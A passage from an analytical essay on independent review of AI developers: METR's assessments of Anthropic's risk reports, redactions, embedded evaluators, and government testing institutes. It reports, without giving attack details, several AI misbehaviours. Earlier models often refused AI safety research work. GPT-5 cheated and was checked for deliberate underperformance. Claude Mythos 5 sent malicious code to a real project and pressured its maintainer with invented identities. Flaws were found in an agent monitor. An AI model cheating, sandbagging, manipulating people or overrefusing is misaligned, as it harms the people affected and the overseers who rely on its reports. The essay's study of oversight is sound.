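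Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so for this assessment it studied records and opinions about them. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. This resembles a silent exit from one part of the review, except that METR was free to report it. Fifteen interviews by a team of this size also fall far short of Chiodo's role-for-role match with the developers.

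### The threshold

On 5 November METR also published a separate review of Anthropic's August report. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying it looks as if Anthropic has crossed the threshold, though she was going by her reading of the assessment and the policy, not an investigation of her own.

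Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. This was enough because the policy counts expected speed-ups as well as observed ones. This does not settle whether the company should have said so in August. METR's review probably had some influence on the timing, though Anthropic's staff had access to the same evidence all along. The filing carries more weight than a blog post because investors can sue over false statements in it.

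The company both wrote the threshold and decided whether it had crossed it. For about three months, an outside reader of the private report could see a case for the opposite answer but was not free to publish it.

### Evidence that only the reviewer may read

METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), warns at the start that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The redacted material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of how quickly Anthropic's methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

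As Mowshowitz reads the report, METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from speeding up further. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, which is one of the report's most important for anyone estimating how much time regulators have.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the material had commercial value and could show competitors how to speed up. This argument for secrecy is stronger here than it usually is, because if the danger is that AI development speeds up out of control, publishing instructions for speeding it up would make the danger worse.

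But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers can't weigh the two motives without seeing the redacted text. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic seems to have kept its promise not to remove findings merely because they were unfavourable. METR published its main estimate, its criticism of the August report, the dropped check and the scale of the redactions, none of which is favourable to the company. METR also says that it at least describes every redaction important to its conclusions.

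The full text might not settle the matter either. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine them. This uncertainty is partly due to a gap in scientific understanding rather than information asymmetry. It also strengthens the case for letting more people examine the evidence, because extra readers help more when evidence is ambiguous.

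Those readers could be officials rather than the general public. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but wants Congress to see the full version and supports a proposal to subpoena it. Brundage and colleagues would also let regulators read the full text in some cases. Neither form of disclosure would help a competitor much, provided that the officials kept the text confidential.

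METR's independence was reasonable but not perfect. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. To its credit, it criticised them anyway, but a certifier shouldn't have to risk its access to do so.

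### Evaluators with desks

Anthropic now wants to make this sort of access routine. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and offices and can see about as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

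The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It would rather show nearly everything to a few experts and let them publish their reasoning and conclusions. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants full transparency about things like how to get around a model's safeguards. The October 2025 review also supports the argument, since METR's second question about training pressure produced a correction that no published document had.

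Still, the reviews give some reason to prioritize publication over verification. Most of the 16-person survey's flaws were visible in the questionnaire. If Anthropic had published the questions and answer options, any competent reader could have spotted the problem with "<50% chance" in an afternoon, without an office or a confidentiality agreement. Attempts to verify the company's answers achieved much less, and reviewers interviewed only one employee in 2025. Publishing a document that contains no dangerous secrets is cheaper than sending in a reviewer, and it doesn't make everyone depend on that reviewer's judgment. Verification becomes more valuable once the company has made a specific, checkable public claim.

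Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because bank examiners work for a government and a bank can't ask them to leave, while METR's access depends on the company's goodwill. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fee, but it says that AI companies have given it access and free model use for its evaluations, research and engineering, so it is hard to call it operationally independent of them.

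Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay for them. If a government could guarantee the evaluators' access, their position would be much closer to that of bank examiners.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, objected at a conference on the day of the announcement that evaluators also need the right expertise and consistent methods, or nobody can compare their results. They may also have to test the software around a model, because a weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one. Six people with full access could still miss the software's effect if they tested only the model.

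### OpenAI, Google and government testers

OpenAI was early to give METR more than chat access to a model. For GPT-5, in August 2025, it provided the model's reasoning and answered an early version of METR's list of assumptions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of this reasoning helped to establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and revealed many instances of cheating by the model. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what the public version left out, including details of the checklist and some longer extracts from the reasoning. He said none of it had affected the conclusions.

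Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spend three weeks looking for vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and that they found several. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this. For a certifier, the repair would be as important as the finding, and it's a hidden action until somebody checks it. Anthropic hosted a similar exercise after one of its employees suggested it.

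Less is publicly known about Google. It gave METR the same kinds of access for the Frontier Risk Report as the other three companies did, but METR chose not to invite comparisons, so readers learn little about Google in particular.

Government institutes have mostly tested models instead of reading company documents, and testing reveals different things. In July 2026, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often.

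METR's staff could hardly have uncovered this in eleven weeks of reading and interviews, because they weren't running the unreleased models. The British institute, in turn, would not have learned from its test that Anthropic was less certain in its private report than in its public one. Anthropic has also credited the institute with seeing earlier models refuse particularly often to help with AI safety research, a problem that had caused the company little trouble in its own work.

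The American institute can receive models with reduced safeguards, but the White House has not published its review rules, so outsiders have little basis for judging what the institute does with those models. The British institute's October report at least shows how a government test went wrong and what the institute did next.

These testers are also less independent of one another than they look. METR works with the British institute, belongs to an American government consortium on AI safety and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. Some overlap is unavoidable because the field is small and skilled people are scarce. But if METR's methods miss a problem, several bodies that seem to be checking independently could miss it too. None of the METR reviews described here had a second outside team repeat part of the work, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

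### What willing companies can show

All these companies took part voluntarily, and Anthropic participated the most. We therefore know most about the developer that was most open to review, and we can infer little about the others from its results. Openness also carries a risk. Anthropic's disputed August wording made the news because Anthropic let METR read the private version. A company that shows nobody its private estimates can't be exposed in this way, which may discourage the next company from volunteering.

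These voluntary reviews showed that an outside team can work inside a frontier developer for eleven weeks and publish unwelcome findings. The reviewers also caught errors, including training pressure wrongly treated as negligible, a missing survey answer, and an estimate made public without its caveat. These errors are minor compared with PIP's silicone fraud, but the companies' own checks had missed them or let them through.

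These outside reviews can't show how often reviewers miss something. In all four of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR ultimately agreed with the company that catastrophic risk was low. Anthropic may have been right each time, but the reviews would look the same if a developer with worse news wouldn't have invited METR in, or if METR gave too much benefit of the doubt to a company it needed.

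A company could test its reviewers the way researchers have tested AI auditors. It could plant a false figure or an altered test result in the documents it hands over, tell a trusted third party what it had done, and see whether the reviewers found the error before signing off.
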